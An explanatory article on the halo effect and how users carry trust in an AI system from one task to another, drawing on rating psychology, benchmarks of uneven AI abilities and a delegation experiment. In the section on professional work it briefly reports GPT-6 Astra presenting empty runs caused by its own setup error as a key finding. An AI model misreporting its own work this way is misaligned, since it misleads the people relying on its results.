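# The halo effect and human trust in AI systems with uneven abilities

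## What is the halo effect, and why does it work fairly well on people?

The halo effect is the tendency to let a good impression of one quality raise one's judgement of other, separate qualities. Psychologists first described it in people judging people, but it also fits a common way of using AI. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to turn an angry draft into a polite letter to the landlord, and the result is better than the tenant could have written. The tenant then photographs the dials of the gas meter, asks the same chatbot for the reading and sends the figure to the gas company without checking it against the meter. The tenant trusts the reading because the letter was good, even though the letter only showed that the chatbot could write letters.

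The same error happens in reverse in the horn effect, where one bad impression lowers a person's judgement of everything else. If the chatbot had written the letter badly, the tenant might have refused its help with the meter, based on equally weak evidence.

The halo effect is a somewhat reasonable shortcut for judging people, because human abilities tend to go together. How closely they go together matters for judging AI systems, which can be good at one task and bad at a similar one in ways users would not expect.

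### Officers and a lecturer

Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, named the halo effect in 1920 after studying how army officers rated their men. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a 1926 textbook, reports several of his figures as correlations, which run from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1 (one rating fixes the other exactly). When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, intelligence correlated .58 with leadership, .64 with character and .51 with physique. Eight judges rated the same men both for general ability as an officer and for ability as a pilot. Those ratings correlated .67 on average, although flying is a specialised skill. For three other raters, physique correlated .31 with intelligence, .39 with leadership and .28 with character. Thorndike thought the figures "too high and too even". The officers seemed "to think of the person in general as rather good or rather inferior",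 and this general feeling influenced each separate rating.

The suspicion was reasonable, but proving it takes an experiment, because ratings can correlate even when one judgement hasn't influenced another. *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gave two reasons. Pleasant people may in fact be better looking on average. Raters may also differ in taste. A football player may like hearty men and admire brawn, while a drama student likes wit and admires a lean face. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men lean, each rater's scores for likability and looks will correlate.

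Their experiment varied how likable the same man seemed. They filmed two seven-minute interviews with a Belgian psychology lecturer who spoke English with a marked accent. In one he was warm and spoke of enjoying the give and take of class discussion. In the other he was cold, allowed little discussion, and gave weekly quizzes because he did not trust students to do the reading. Of 118 students at the University of Michigan, half saw the warm film and half saw the cold one. The students rated on an eight-point scale how much they would like him as a teacher. They also rated how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

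Liking for the lecturer averaged 5.48 in the warm group and 3.18 in the cold group, and the other ratings differed in the same direction. Most students who saw him act warm found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw him act cold found them irritating. About half the warm group found his accent appealing, while the overwhelming majority of the cold group found it irritating.

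The man in the films might have smiled more when he acted warm, so Nisbett and Wilson showed the films without sound to 34 other students. These students' ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between the two versions, which rules out smiles and gestures as the explanation. The accent result is the least secure of the three, because a silent film can't show whether his accent was softer in the warm version. There was also no neutral film, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from warmth raising the ratings (halo) and how much from coldness lowering them (horn).

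The students did not notice this effect. Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of them whether their liking for the lecturer had affected their other ratings, and most said it had not. They asked 56 others whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the film in which he acted cold said these traits had made them like him less, which reverses cause and effect. Most students stuck to their denials when questioned further, some of them heatedly. Asking users whether an AI's earlier success has influenced them is therefore unlikely to reveal much, so researchers have to vary that success and measure how users' judgments change.

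Nisbett and Wilson also distinguished a weak form of the halo effect from a strong one. In the weak form, people know nothing about a quality and infer it from their general impression, like the tenant who sends off the meter reading unchecked. In the strong form, the impression changes how they judge something they can inspect for themselves, as it would for a tenant who looked at the dials, saw that the figure did not quite fit and accepted it anyway.

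An experiment that Landy and Sigall published in 1974 is relevant to the strong form of the halo effect because the judges could read the work they were grading. Sixty male students graded essays on a scale of 1 to 9. Some saw a photograph of an attractive woman as the supposed author, some saw an unattractive woman, and some saw no photograph. The well-written essay earned 6.7 with the attractive photograph, 6.6 with none and 5.9 with the unattractive one, so nearly the whole effect was a penalty for the unattractive author. The attractive photograph did help the poor essay, which earned 5.2 with it and 4.7 with no photograph.

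### True and illusory halo

Ratings of two qualities can correlate because the qualities themselves do, or because the rater fails to distinguish them. In the early 1980s, researchers on workplace ratings, including William Cooper, began to separate true halo, the actual correlation between the qualities, from illusory halo, the correlation that the rater adds. If supervisors' ratings of punctuality and skill correlate at .60, but careful measurement finds a correlation of .40, then roughly .20 is illusory.

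Raters can add correlation between scores in several ways. *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) describes three, drawn from Fisicaro and Lance (1990). A rater may let a general impression influence every score. A single striking feature, such as legible handwriting or a strong voice, may dominate the rater's judgment. Or the rater may fail to distinguish the criteria because they are tired or don't know the scoring guidelines well.

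The subtraction in the punctuality example is easy only because the example gives the true correlation, which nobody knows in most workplaces. Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, proposed comparing ordinary raters with experts, but experts are expensive and may show some halo themselves. Another method is to have a different rater score each quality, so that one rater's impression can't spread across the scores. Even then, all the raters may be influenced by the same feature, such as handwriting.

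Eckes and Jin looked for illusory halo in essay marks from a German language examination, using a statistical model that Jin and Chiu had developed. The model uses the fact that some criteria are harder to satisfy than others. A candidate may well earn the same mark for vocabulary and structure if the two are equally hard, but if one is much harder, a rater who keeps giving equal marks is probably not judging them separately. Among 12 trained raters who scored nine criteria, Eckes and Jin identified three who may have been subject to illusory halo. The model described the data no better than a simpler one without halo, so this is modest evidence, but it suggests that raters differ and that trained raters often judge criteria separately.

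Other work gives more reason to doubt that the halo effect works well. Murphy and Reynolds (1988), in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, showed people sets of videotapes that varied widely in how strongly the qualities shown were correlated. The correlations in the viewers' ratings changed little, and only extreme differences between the sets produced reliable differences in the ratings. This may be the most worrying result in the rating literature for anyone judging something with an uneven profile, since it implies that people can watch an uneven performance and rate it almost as if it were even.

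Yet raters do not always make traits look more closely related than they are. Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe (1990), in *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings*, discuss several studies in which the true correlation was higher than the correlation in the ratings. Balzer and Sulsky (1992) concluded that researchers had no agreed definition of halo. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, reviewed the classic view that halo is common, inflates correlations and does harm, and judged every major element of it wrong or problematic. They called for a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research.

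That criticism weakens Thorndike's kind of evidence much more than Nisbett and Wilson's. The correlations in the officers' ratings mix true and illusory halo in unknown proportions. The lecturer experiment compares two groups who judged the same man, so its result doesn't depend on an estimate of how strongly warmth and good looks go together in the population.

It is also unclear whether the error does any damage. Funder (1987), in *Errors and Mistakes*, argued that psychologists had confused errors, which are departures from a model of correct judgement in the laboratory, with mistakes, which are wrong judgements about real people. He compared halo with a well-known optical illusion in which two equal lines are drawn across a pair of converging rails and the upper one looks longer. This judgement is wrong on paper but would be right along a real railway, because an object near the horizon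 is usually larger than a nearby object that casts an image of the same size on the eye. Funder pointed to a handful of studies in which raters were trained to avoid errors such as halo and researchers then checked their ratings against outside criteria. Accuracy either failed to improve or got worse, as one would expect if qualities really do go together, since a rater who suppresses the general impression then throws away information.

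### How far one ability predicts another

For mental abilities there is a century of measurement. Charles Spearman, a British psychologist working in the early 1900s, found that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. As *The Raven's Coloured Progressive Matrices in Healthy Children* recounts, he also noticed that the correlations were often not strong. He therefore divided each score into a part common to all the tests, the general factor or *g*, and a part specific to the test at hand. In standard units, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the idea is

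score on test *i* = λᵢ × *g* + √(1 − λᵢ²) × *s*ᵢ

where *s*ᵢ is whatever is peculiar to test *i*, measurement error included. The square of λᵢ is the share of variance on that test that the general factor explains. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their λs.

Researchers have found this pattern almost everywhere they have looked. *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* analysed 97 samples with 52,340 people in total. In 71 samples, the analysis clearly produced a single factor. In 23 of the other 26, it produced several factors, which in turn yielded one general factor. The first factor explained 45.9% of the variance on average, with a standard deviation of 12.9 percentage points between samples. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a typical range of 40% to 60% for intelligence tests. If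 every test depends equally on the general factor, a share of 46% means that any two tests have a correlation somewhat above .4.

Individual sets of tests vary widely around that figure. When 217 adults in Ecuador took 11 cognitive tests, all 55 correlations between pairs of tests were positive and large, according to *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*. But *g versus c*, which compares the intelligence of individuals and of groups, notes that low, zero and even negative correlations often appear in the published tables. In *Fluid intelligence is related to capacity in memory as well as attention*, only a slight majority of the correlations between tasks were positive, and fewer than half reached .1. That study included some tasks that the researchers did not expect to depend much on general reasoning. Everyday tasks are not chosen to measure intelligence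 either, so the correlations between them may also be weak.

If scores follow a bell curve, the correlation between two tasks can be used to predict how a person who did well on one will do on the other. Someone who beats 84% of people on the first task is one standard deviation above average. With a correlation of .45, the best guess is that this person will beat about 67% of people on the second task, with a 31% chance of falling below average. The table repeats the calculation for other correlations. It also shows how often the person who does better of two on the first task also does better on the second.

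| Correlation between the tasks | Variance on the second task that the first explains | Chance that someone at the 84th percentile on the first is below average on the second | Chance that the better of two people on the first is also better on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | 1% | 46% | 53% |
| .30 | 9% | 38% | 60% |
| .45 | 20% | 31% | 65% |
| .60 | 36% | 23% | 70% |

If scores on two jobs correlate at .45, a manager who gives the second job to whoever did the first one better will choose correctly about two times in three, which is well above chance and takes no extra effort. But the first score is a poor forecast of how one person will do on one task. It leaves 80% of the variance in the second score unexplained, and using it reduces the typical error by only about a tenth compared with guessing that everyone is average. Even knowing a person's general ability exactly would leave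 a little over half of the variance on a single test unexplained.

Human judges seem to expect a stronger correlation than this. The intelligence and physique ratings that one judge gave the 137 cadets correlated at .51, which is higher than the usual correlation between two mental tests. Ratings differ from test scores, and nobody knows the true correlation among those cadets, but it would be surprising if physique predicted intelligence better than one mental test predicts another.

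All of these figures describe differences among people. They justify a modest inference from one human skill to another, but not the same inference about a machine.

### Difficulty and fluency as clues

People also use similar shortcuts, such as judging ability by the difficulty of what someone has done. For example, we assume that a colleague who can prove theorems can add up a restaurant bill. This mostly holds for people, because those who master a hard task have usually learned the easier one along the way.

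A 1977 experiment comes close to showing how this can go wrong. Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz randomly assigned pairs of people to be questioner or contestant in a quiz, with the questioner making up the questions. Afterwards the contestants rated themselves as having less general knowledge than the questioners, and so did people who watched a re-enactment. Both groups failed to allow for the questioners' advantage in choosing the subject. Anyone who watches a product demonstration is in a similar position, because the seller picks the tasks.

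Funder defended the people in the quiz study, arguing that better performance usually does reflect greater ability outside a rigged game, and that a person has to learn this rule before applying it too widely. In a study of 14-year-olds that he ran with Jack Block, the boys least prone to the error were also the least socially competent and well adjusted, though the pattern was weaker among girls. His defence is a good one for dealings between people, but it depends on the usual link between performance and ability, which a user who meets a new kind of system has had no chance to learn.

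Fluent, confident speech is another clue. Someone who explains a tax rule without hedging or hunting for words has probably dealt with tax rules before. Similarly, a strong voice or legible handwriting, both on the list that Eckes and Jin cite, can lead examiners to give an argument a higher mark. But a chatbot may sound the same whatever the task. It may give the tenant's meter reading in the same confident prose as the letter, whether or not the figure is right.

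### Trust, reliance and calibration

An inflated opinion does harm only when somebody acts on it, so it helps to separate what users believe from what they do. The usual terms for these, trust and reliance, come from research on people working with automated machinery, which John Lee and Katrina See reviewed in 2004. Trust is a person's belief that a system will do a given task well, and reliance is acting on the system's output. Researchers can observe reliance directly, but they generally have to ask people about their trust.

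Trust and reliance don't always match. A tenant may doubt a meter reading but submit it anyway because the deadline is tonight and the meter is behind a locked door. A doctor may think highly of a diagnostic program but ignore its advice because the hospital requires a second human opinion. Researchers who measure only stated trust can therefore miss what people would do, and if they measure only reliance, they can misread why people did it.

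Over-trust means believing a system is more accurate on a task than it is, and under-trust means believing it is less accurate. Calibration is how closely a person's estimate of the system's accuracy matches its actual accuracy. Someone who expects a system to be right 70% of the time is well calibrated if it is, even though the system is mediocre.

Calibration also depends on which tasks are averaged together. Suppose the chatbot gets 95% of letters and 65% of meter readings right, but the tenant has one general opinion of it and expects 80% on both. The tenant's trust is calibrated on average, but it is 15 points too low for letters and 15 points too high for meter readings. As a result, the tenant will waste time checking good letters and send off bad readings.

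## How uneven are AI systems, and where do their weak spots fall?

In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to settle since 1859. In the same month, researchers at Google published a set of simple questions that AI models sometimes get wrong. One question, which models from several companies got wrong, was how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them.

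The tenant's chatbot was an invented example, but tests from the autumn of 2026 provide real figures. One of the weakest areas in those tests resembles reading a gas meter from a photograph.

### Simple questions, asked many times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on 544 questions that people can usually answer in about a minute. The tasks include counting objects, naming colours, following an arrow and reversing a string of letters. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three variants that change the names, order or layout but require the same skill. The researchers gave every question to 18 models six times, without letting them search the web or run code.

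On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. By this stricter measure, the five best averaged 85.8%. The table shows five of the 18 models, with separate scores on the stricter measure for two kinds of question.

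| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct | All 16, mathematics and symbols | All 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 92.5% | 68.9% | 93.3% | 47.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.7% | 67.6% | 85.3% | 55.7% |

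Part of the drop occurs because small error rates add up over 16 answers. But if GPT-6.2 Astra made its errors at random, 97.8% accuracy on a single try would give it only a 70% chance of getting a question right all 16 times. It did so for 92.4% of questions, because it tended to fail the same few on every try. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and half from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others. Users can learn to avoid questions that a model always gets wrong, but one that it gets wrong on one try in six may look safe for a long while.

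A model's failure on one question was a poor guide to how it did on the rest of the family. Among the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. In one family on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failures in 108 tries, while the other three questions together accounted for 11 in 324. Kelly and colleagues didn't give people the variants, so there is no human figure for comparison. Still, these results suggest that testing a system on one example is a weak basis for trusting it with the next.

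An AI judge sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% of them to visual perception. A second judge, from another company, attributed 72%. Only 58% of the questions came with an image, so the mix of questions doesn't fully explain the high share. The most common faults were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). The tenant's task was prone to the first fault, because reading a gas meter means judging the positions of several small pointers. Models also had consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 questions about images that ordinary people can answer reliably.

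The models often did relatively poorly on the kinds of questions that people found easiest. Four people tried each original question, including many that the researchers later dropped. These people did worst on mathematics and symbols (76%) and best on vision (84%), whereas the models averaged 98% on mathematics and symbols and 83% on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −.64. People had the most trouble with logical deduction questions, which the models almost always solved.

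Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had failed, so these figures don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. This selection could also exaggerate the contrast with people, who had to work without calculators. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so most of the failures came from models that weren't used to choose the questions.

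### Professional work

Longer tasks reveal a different kind of unevenness. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks that its own staff do and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

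The models did some tasks well and closely related ones badly. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. But when the model had to design a graphic from many examples of Epoch's style, it crammed in so much information that the result was hard to read. GPT-6 Astra could write and run a pilot experiment, but it gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported those empty runs as a key finding about the models.

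In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a round of tests with newer models. Again, none of the six met the standard for employees, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of overall capability. On the simple questions from Kelly and colleagues, Astra scored nearly 19 points higher than Fable 5.2 on the stricter measure, so someone who had seen only one of these results would have picked the weaker model for the other job.

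OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes similar contrasts within a single field, AI research, where coding agents speed up the company's work but perform unevenly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model).

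In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) argues that the weak spots of the best models are now in taste and judgement rather than simple errors. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. This is one person's experience with a few projects, and the results on simple pictures show that elementary errors haven't disappeared. Mollick is probably right about written work, though, where a user is now more likely to get a competent answer that misses the point than an obvious blunder.

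### Earlier evidence

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, called this pattern "jagged intelligence" in July 2024. He gave the example of models that could solve complex mathematical problems but would say that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. He contrasted them with people, whose abilities mostly grow together from birth to adulthood. A related phrase, the "jagged frontier", came from a 2023 experiment with management consultants.

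Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested the pattern more systematically in *Nature* in 2024. They gave several families of language models, including early GPT and LLaMA models, problems such as addition and anagrams, and ranked the problems by how hard people would find them. Larger and more refined models got more answers right, but much of the gain was on hard problems, and they still made errors on easy ones. The researchers found no range of easy tasks where a user could rely on those models without checking.

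Those models are several generations old, and the finding no longer holds in the same form. GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 answers right in 98.3% of the mathematics and symbol families, even though Kelly and colleagues had chosen the questions to expose models' errors. Some systems now rarely fail across large areas, but how hard a task is for people is still a poor guide to where those areas end.

### Why the profile is uneven

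This unevenness has several causes. One is probably the training data, which contains far more examples of some tasks than of others. A model may also default to what appeared most often in its training. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues collected, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered version it was given.

Another proposed cause is training on tasks that a computer can check. Developers improve models by setting them problems and rewarding correct answers. A program can verify proofs or run code millions of times, but someone has to judge whether a chart is clear or a research question is worth asking. Epoch's results fit this account, since the models did better at coding and data analysis than at work involving judgement. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks also tend to favour tasks that are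 easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models with those benchmarks in mind. Published scores therefore come largely from the kinds of task on which models are strongest. This evidence is circumstantial, however, because open-ended work may just be harder.

Vision seems to need a separate explanation. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned before answering, its score on the stricter measure fell from 97.5% to 55.1% for mathematics and symbols, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% for vision. Reasoning seems to help a model work with information it already has. If the model misreads a pointer at the start, reasoning for longer may just produce a more careful argument from the wrong reading.

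Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, looked for causes in networks small enough to test on every possible board of a simple game. Each round of the game places four weights in five slots, and adding up the weights in each slot gives five sums. Only the first sum affects what happens next:

- If it is high, a hidden switch turns on.
- If it is low, the switch turns off.
- If it is in between, the switch stays as it was.

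When the switch is on, the next board has a 1/2 chance of being high and a 1/4 chance of being low. When it is off, those two chances swap. The network has to predict the chances, so it needs to know the first slot's category and the position of the switch.

The trained networks' average error on ordinary games was more than thirty times smaller than the pass mark, but this low average hid a complete failure on particular inputs. Tsiokos found the failure with test sequences that began with a high or low board, followed by up to eight in-between boards. An in-between board comes up a quarter of the time in ordinary play, so eight in a row have a chance of about 1 in 65,000. In the worst cases, the predicted chances were off by about 0.25, the same error a network would make if it had the switch in the wrong position.

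Tsiokos also examined what the networks had learned about the sums. A simple statistical method could recover the first slot's sum from a network's internal state 97% to 98% of the time, but the other four sums only 5% to 10% of the time. Adding up the second slot is no harder than adding up the first, but the training had never rewarded it. A person who mastered the game could add up any of the slots. The shortcut about the colleague who proves theorems fails here because a network can master a harder task while learning only the part of the easier one that it needs.

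Supplying the missing knowledge helped, but how much depended on its format. Tsiokos gave some networks the exact sums, with a separate input for each possible value, and they misread at most two of the 24,435 possible boards. Networks given the same sums as ordinary numbers misread between 10 and 317. In another experiment, part of a network initially calculated every sum perfectly, but a single step of further training on the prediction task introduced errors. If larger systems behave the same way, training a model to improve one skill could damage another without anyone noticing. Whether they do is an open question, because these networks had only a few dozen units and played one artificial game.

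### Do AI models have a general factor?

AI models that do well on one test usually do well on others, just as people do. Ilić and Gignac (2024) reported a strong general factor in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. Besides general capability, Epoch AI (2025) described a smaller factor in benchmark scores, which it named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models stood out on it. These models were relatively strong at working as agents and relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

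Newer results are similar. Across the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, scores for mathematics and symbols correlate at .87 with scores for vision, about twice the usual correlation between two human mental tests. If a correlation of .45 makes the halo effect a tolerable shortcut for judging people, a correlation of .87 might seem to make it an excellent one for judging AI.

It doesn't, because the correlation compares models with one another, while a user usually wants to know which tasks to give one model. The scores in this table are invented.

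| Model | Letters | Sums | Meter readings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40% | 35% | 15% | 30% |
| Q | 55% | 50% | 30% | 45% |
| R | 70% | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| S | 85% | 90% | 50% | 75% |
| T | 90% | 70% | 65% | 75% |

The correlations between the three tasks are .98, .90 and .79, and a single factor accounts for about 93% of the variation. Even so, model S gets half of its meter readings wrong. Its success with letters correctly implies that it reads meters better than P, Q and R do, but not that it reads them well. Every model in the table is worse at meters than at letters. The correlations don't reflect this gap because calculating them involves subtracting each task's average, so lowering every meter score by ten points would leave them unchanged.

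The general factor also doesn't separate S from T, which have the same average even though S is better at sums and T is better at meters. Real models differ in this way too. Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were within two points of each other on the stricter measure in Kelly and colleagues' test, but Gemini was eight points ahead on mathematics and symbols, and Claude was eight points ahead on vision. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. Both of those models now have successors.

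With people, we can usually fill in what the correlation leaves out, because most of us know roughly how well an average adult writes a letter or reads a dial. Learning that someone is above average then tells us what to expect. Few users know how well an average AI model reads a dial. All 18 models in Kelly and colleagues' test scored 8 to 45 points lower on vision than on mathematics and symbols. A user who knew only that a model was one of the best couldn't have worked that out.

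The high correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. Testing small models alongside the largest ones is a little like testing children alongside adults, which makes almost any two abilities appear closely linked. The correlation between mathematics and vision is .87 across all 18 models but .73 among the best nine. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, but we would expect a smaller correlation among models of similar strength, and users are most likely to be choosing between such models.

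*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) asked models for as many distinct, coherent ideas as possible in answer to open-ended questions. Scores on general and scientific questions correlated at .76, yet individual models were strong in some sciences and weak in others. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed matter physics and less well in nanoscience. The stronger models also varied more from question to question, partly because of the scoring, since a model that averages thirty ideas has more room to vary than one that averages five. The study used older models, so the particular strengths and weaknesses may have changed since.

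### A model of the gaps

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, works out what an uneven profile means for someone deciding whether to use a system. Gans places all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer to each task is a number. The answers vary randomly along the line, following Brownian motion, so the further apart two tasks are, the more their answers tend to differ. The variance of the difference between two answers equals the distance between the tasks.

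The system knows the correct answer at certain scattered points, which Gans calls knowledge points. For a task between two of them, it draws a straight line from one known answer to the other and reads off its estimate. If the task is at distance *a* from the known point on its left and distance *b* from the one on its right, then

expected squared error = *a* × *b* / (*a* + *b*)

The error is zero at a knowledge point and largest in the middle of a gap, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. The average error over the gap is a sixth of its length. Long gaps therefore do harm in two ways, since they have larger errors and contain more tasks.

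Gans illustrates this with a bridge. The knowledge points are pylons, and the planks between them sag more when the span is longer. Suppose that spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under the walker's feet is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

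Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If the knowledge points are scattered completely at random, the effect is even larger, and the average gap a user falls into is exactly twice the average of all gaps.

Suppose the walker can tolerate an average span of up to 6 metres. The engineer's figure is below that limit, so the bridge looks safe, but the average span the walker meets is 6.8 metres, and the walker would be right to stay off it. Gans sets the value of using the system at 1 minus a penalty that grows with the error, and the value of not using it at 0. For this walker, using it is worth 1 − 6.8/6, or about −0.13 per task.

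A user who can see the pylons does better. By using only the short spans, they gain 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67, on 20% of tasks, which averages +0.13 over all tasks. Knowing where the same system is reliable turns a loss into a gain. This user could also use the first 1.2 metres at either end of a long span, where the error is still small enough to be worth accepting.

Improving the system corresponds to doubling the number of pylons, which shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres and lowers the walker's average from 6.8 to 3.4. The bridge is now good enough to cross without looking, so seeing the pylons matters less. But the longer spans still make up 80% of the distance. Gans uses this to explain why headline scores can improve while surprising failures continue. The failures do become smaller, which is easy to overlook when focusing on the unchanged pattern.

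Real users can't see in advance where the system is reliable, so they have to learn by trying it. Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes sharply from one task to the next. As a rough illustration, if tasks vary only in length, and a user divides length into ten levels, there are ten regions to test. With ten levels each of length, subject, language, format and difficulty, there are 100,000.

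### The assumptions behind Gans's results

The engineer's average is 5 and the walker's is 6.8 because the engineer counts each span once, while the walker counts each metre once. A benchmark that sampled tasks as users encounter them would give 6.8. But users may not spread their tasks evenly, since many ask about common subjects, for which there is probably plenty of training data. A walker who spent 80% of the time on short spans would average only 3.2 metres, and the engineer's figure would then be too pessimistic. Researchers therefore have to measure whether error rates are higher in use than on benchmarks, and the answer may well differ between a student asking about algebra and a lawyer asking about an obscure statute.

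The result on scaling assumes that improvement adds knowledge points everywhere at the same rate. Relative unevenness will grow if developers add points mainly where a computer can check the answers, and shrink if they look for the longest gaps and fill those first. Gans's restriction to a single line matters less, because with more dimensions the gaps become regions, and a user's task is still more likely to fall in a large region than in a small one.

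A more doubtful assumption is that a system is safest close to what it knows. In Kelly and colleagues' test of altered puzzles, the model got a question wrong that was almost identical to a famous one. In Gans's model, very close tasks have similar expected errors, but the AI models that Kelly and colleagues tested often failed one variant of a question and answered the other three perfectly. Either the gaps are extremely narrow, or questions that seem similar to people aren't close together for the AI. Both possibilities would make it even harder for users to learn where the system is reliable.

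Gans's learner also uses each result well, treating a correct answer as evidence mainly about similar tasks, whereas a user influenced by the halo effect would treat one good letter as evidence about every part of the bridge.

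## Do people carry their opinion of an AI from one task to the next?

People carry some of their opinion of an AI from one task to the next. In the most detailed experiment so far, a large difference in how well an AI did on one task changed people's expectations for the next by only about five percentage points. Whether even that small a shift is a mistake depends on how well the AI's performance on one task predicts its performance on another.

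To test whether a chatbot's good letters make a tenant trust its meter readings, a researcher has to vary only the quality of the letters. One group sees the chatbot write good letters and another sees it write bad ones, then both groups judge the same meter readings. If the first group trusts the readings more, the letters must be the reason. Nisbett and Wilson used this design when they varied a lecturer's warmth and asked students about his accent.

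Asking people how much they trust an AI on several tasks wouldn't be enough to show that their opinion carries over from one task to the next. People who trust easily would give it high ratings for both letters and meters even if neither opinion had affected the other.

### One assistant, three tasks

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 American adults used one simulated AI assistant for three tasks in turn. The researchers scripted its answers so that it got 30% of grammar questions right, 60% of one-day travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. These scripted figures don't measure what AI can do now.

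Each person worked through ten items per task, with the tasks in a randomly assigned order. On each item, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to get the next item right. They also gave an estimate before the first item of each task. This starting estimate reveals any carry-over, because they had not yet seen any of the AI's work on the new task.

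People whose final estimate on one task was 10 points higher began the next task with an estimate about 3 points higher, or 4.3 points higher in a simpler analysis. Some of this link may reflect how trusting people are in general, because the researchers didn't assign the final estimates, which depended on each person's trust as well as on what the AI did. In the same experiment, people who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation gave starting estimates about 8 points higher.

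This problem can be avoided because the tasks came in random order. Trusting people were no more likely to reach the travel plans after seeing the AI get 90% of picture questions right than after seeing it get 30% of grammar questions right. If the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task predicts people's starting estimate for the next one, disposition can't be the reason. The article's appendices contain this test and two others.

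| What the analysis uses to predict the starting estimate | Change in the starting estimate per 10 points | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Final estimate on the previous task | +3.0 | Yes |
| AI's actual accuracy on the previous task | +0.9 | Yes |
| AI's actual accuracy, with the final estimate held constant | +0.2 | No |
| Final estimate, comparing each person only with themselves | +0.4 | No |

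The second row is the best evidence of a halo. Raising the AI's accuracy on one task from 30% to 90% raised people's starting estimate on the next by about 5 points. The third row doesn't contradict this, because accuracy presumably affects the next estimate by changing a person's opinion of the AI, so its estimated effect is small once the analysis holds that opinion constant. The article's main text says the 0.2 came from using accuracy in place of people's estimates, but the appendix shows that this analysis included both.

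The comparison in the last row is too unreliable to show that disposition explains everything, because each person provides only two starting estimates that follow another task. If someone begins the second task unusually optimistic, their final estimate for that task will probably be higher, but their starting estimate also has less room to rise between the second task and the third. The analysis therefore tends to show a negative relationship even where there is none, which could hide a real positive one.

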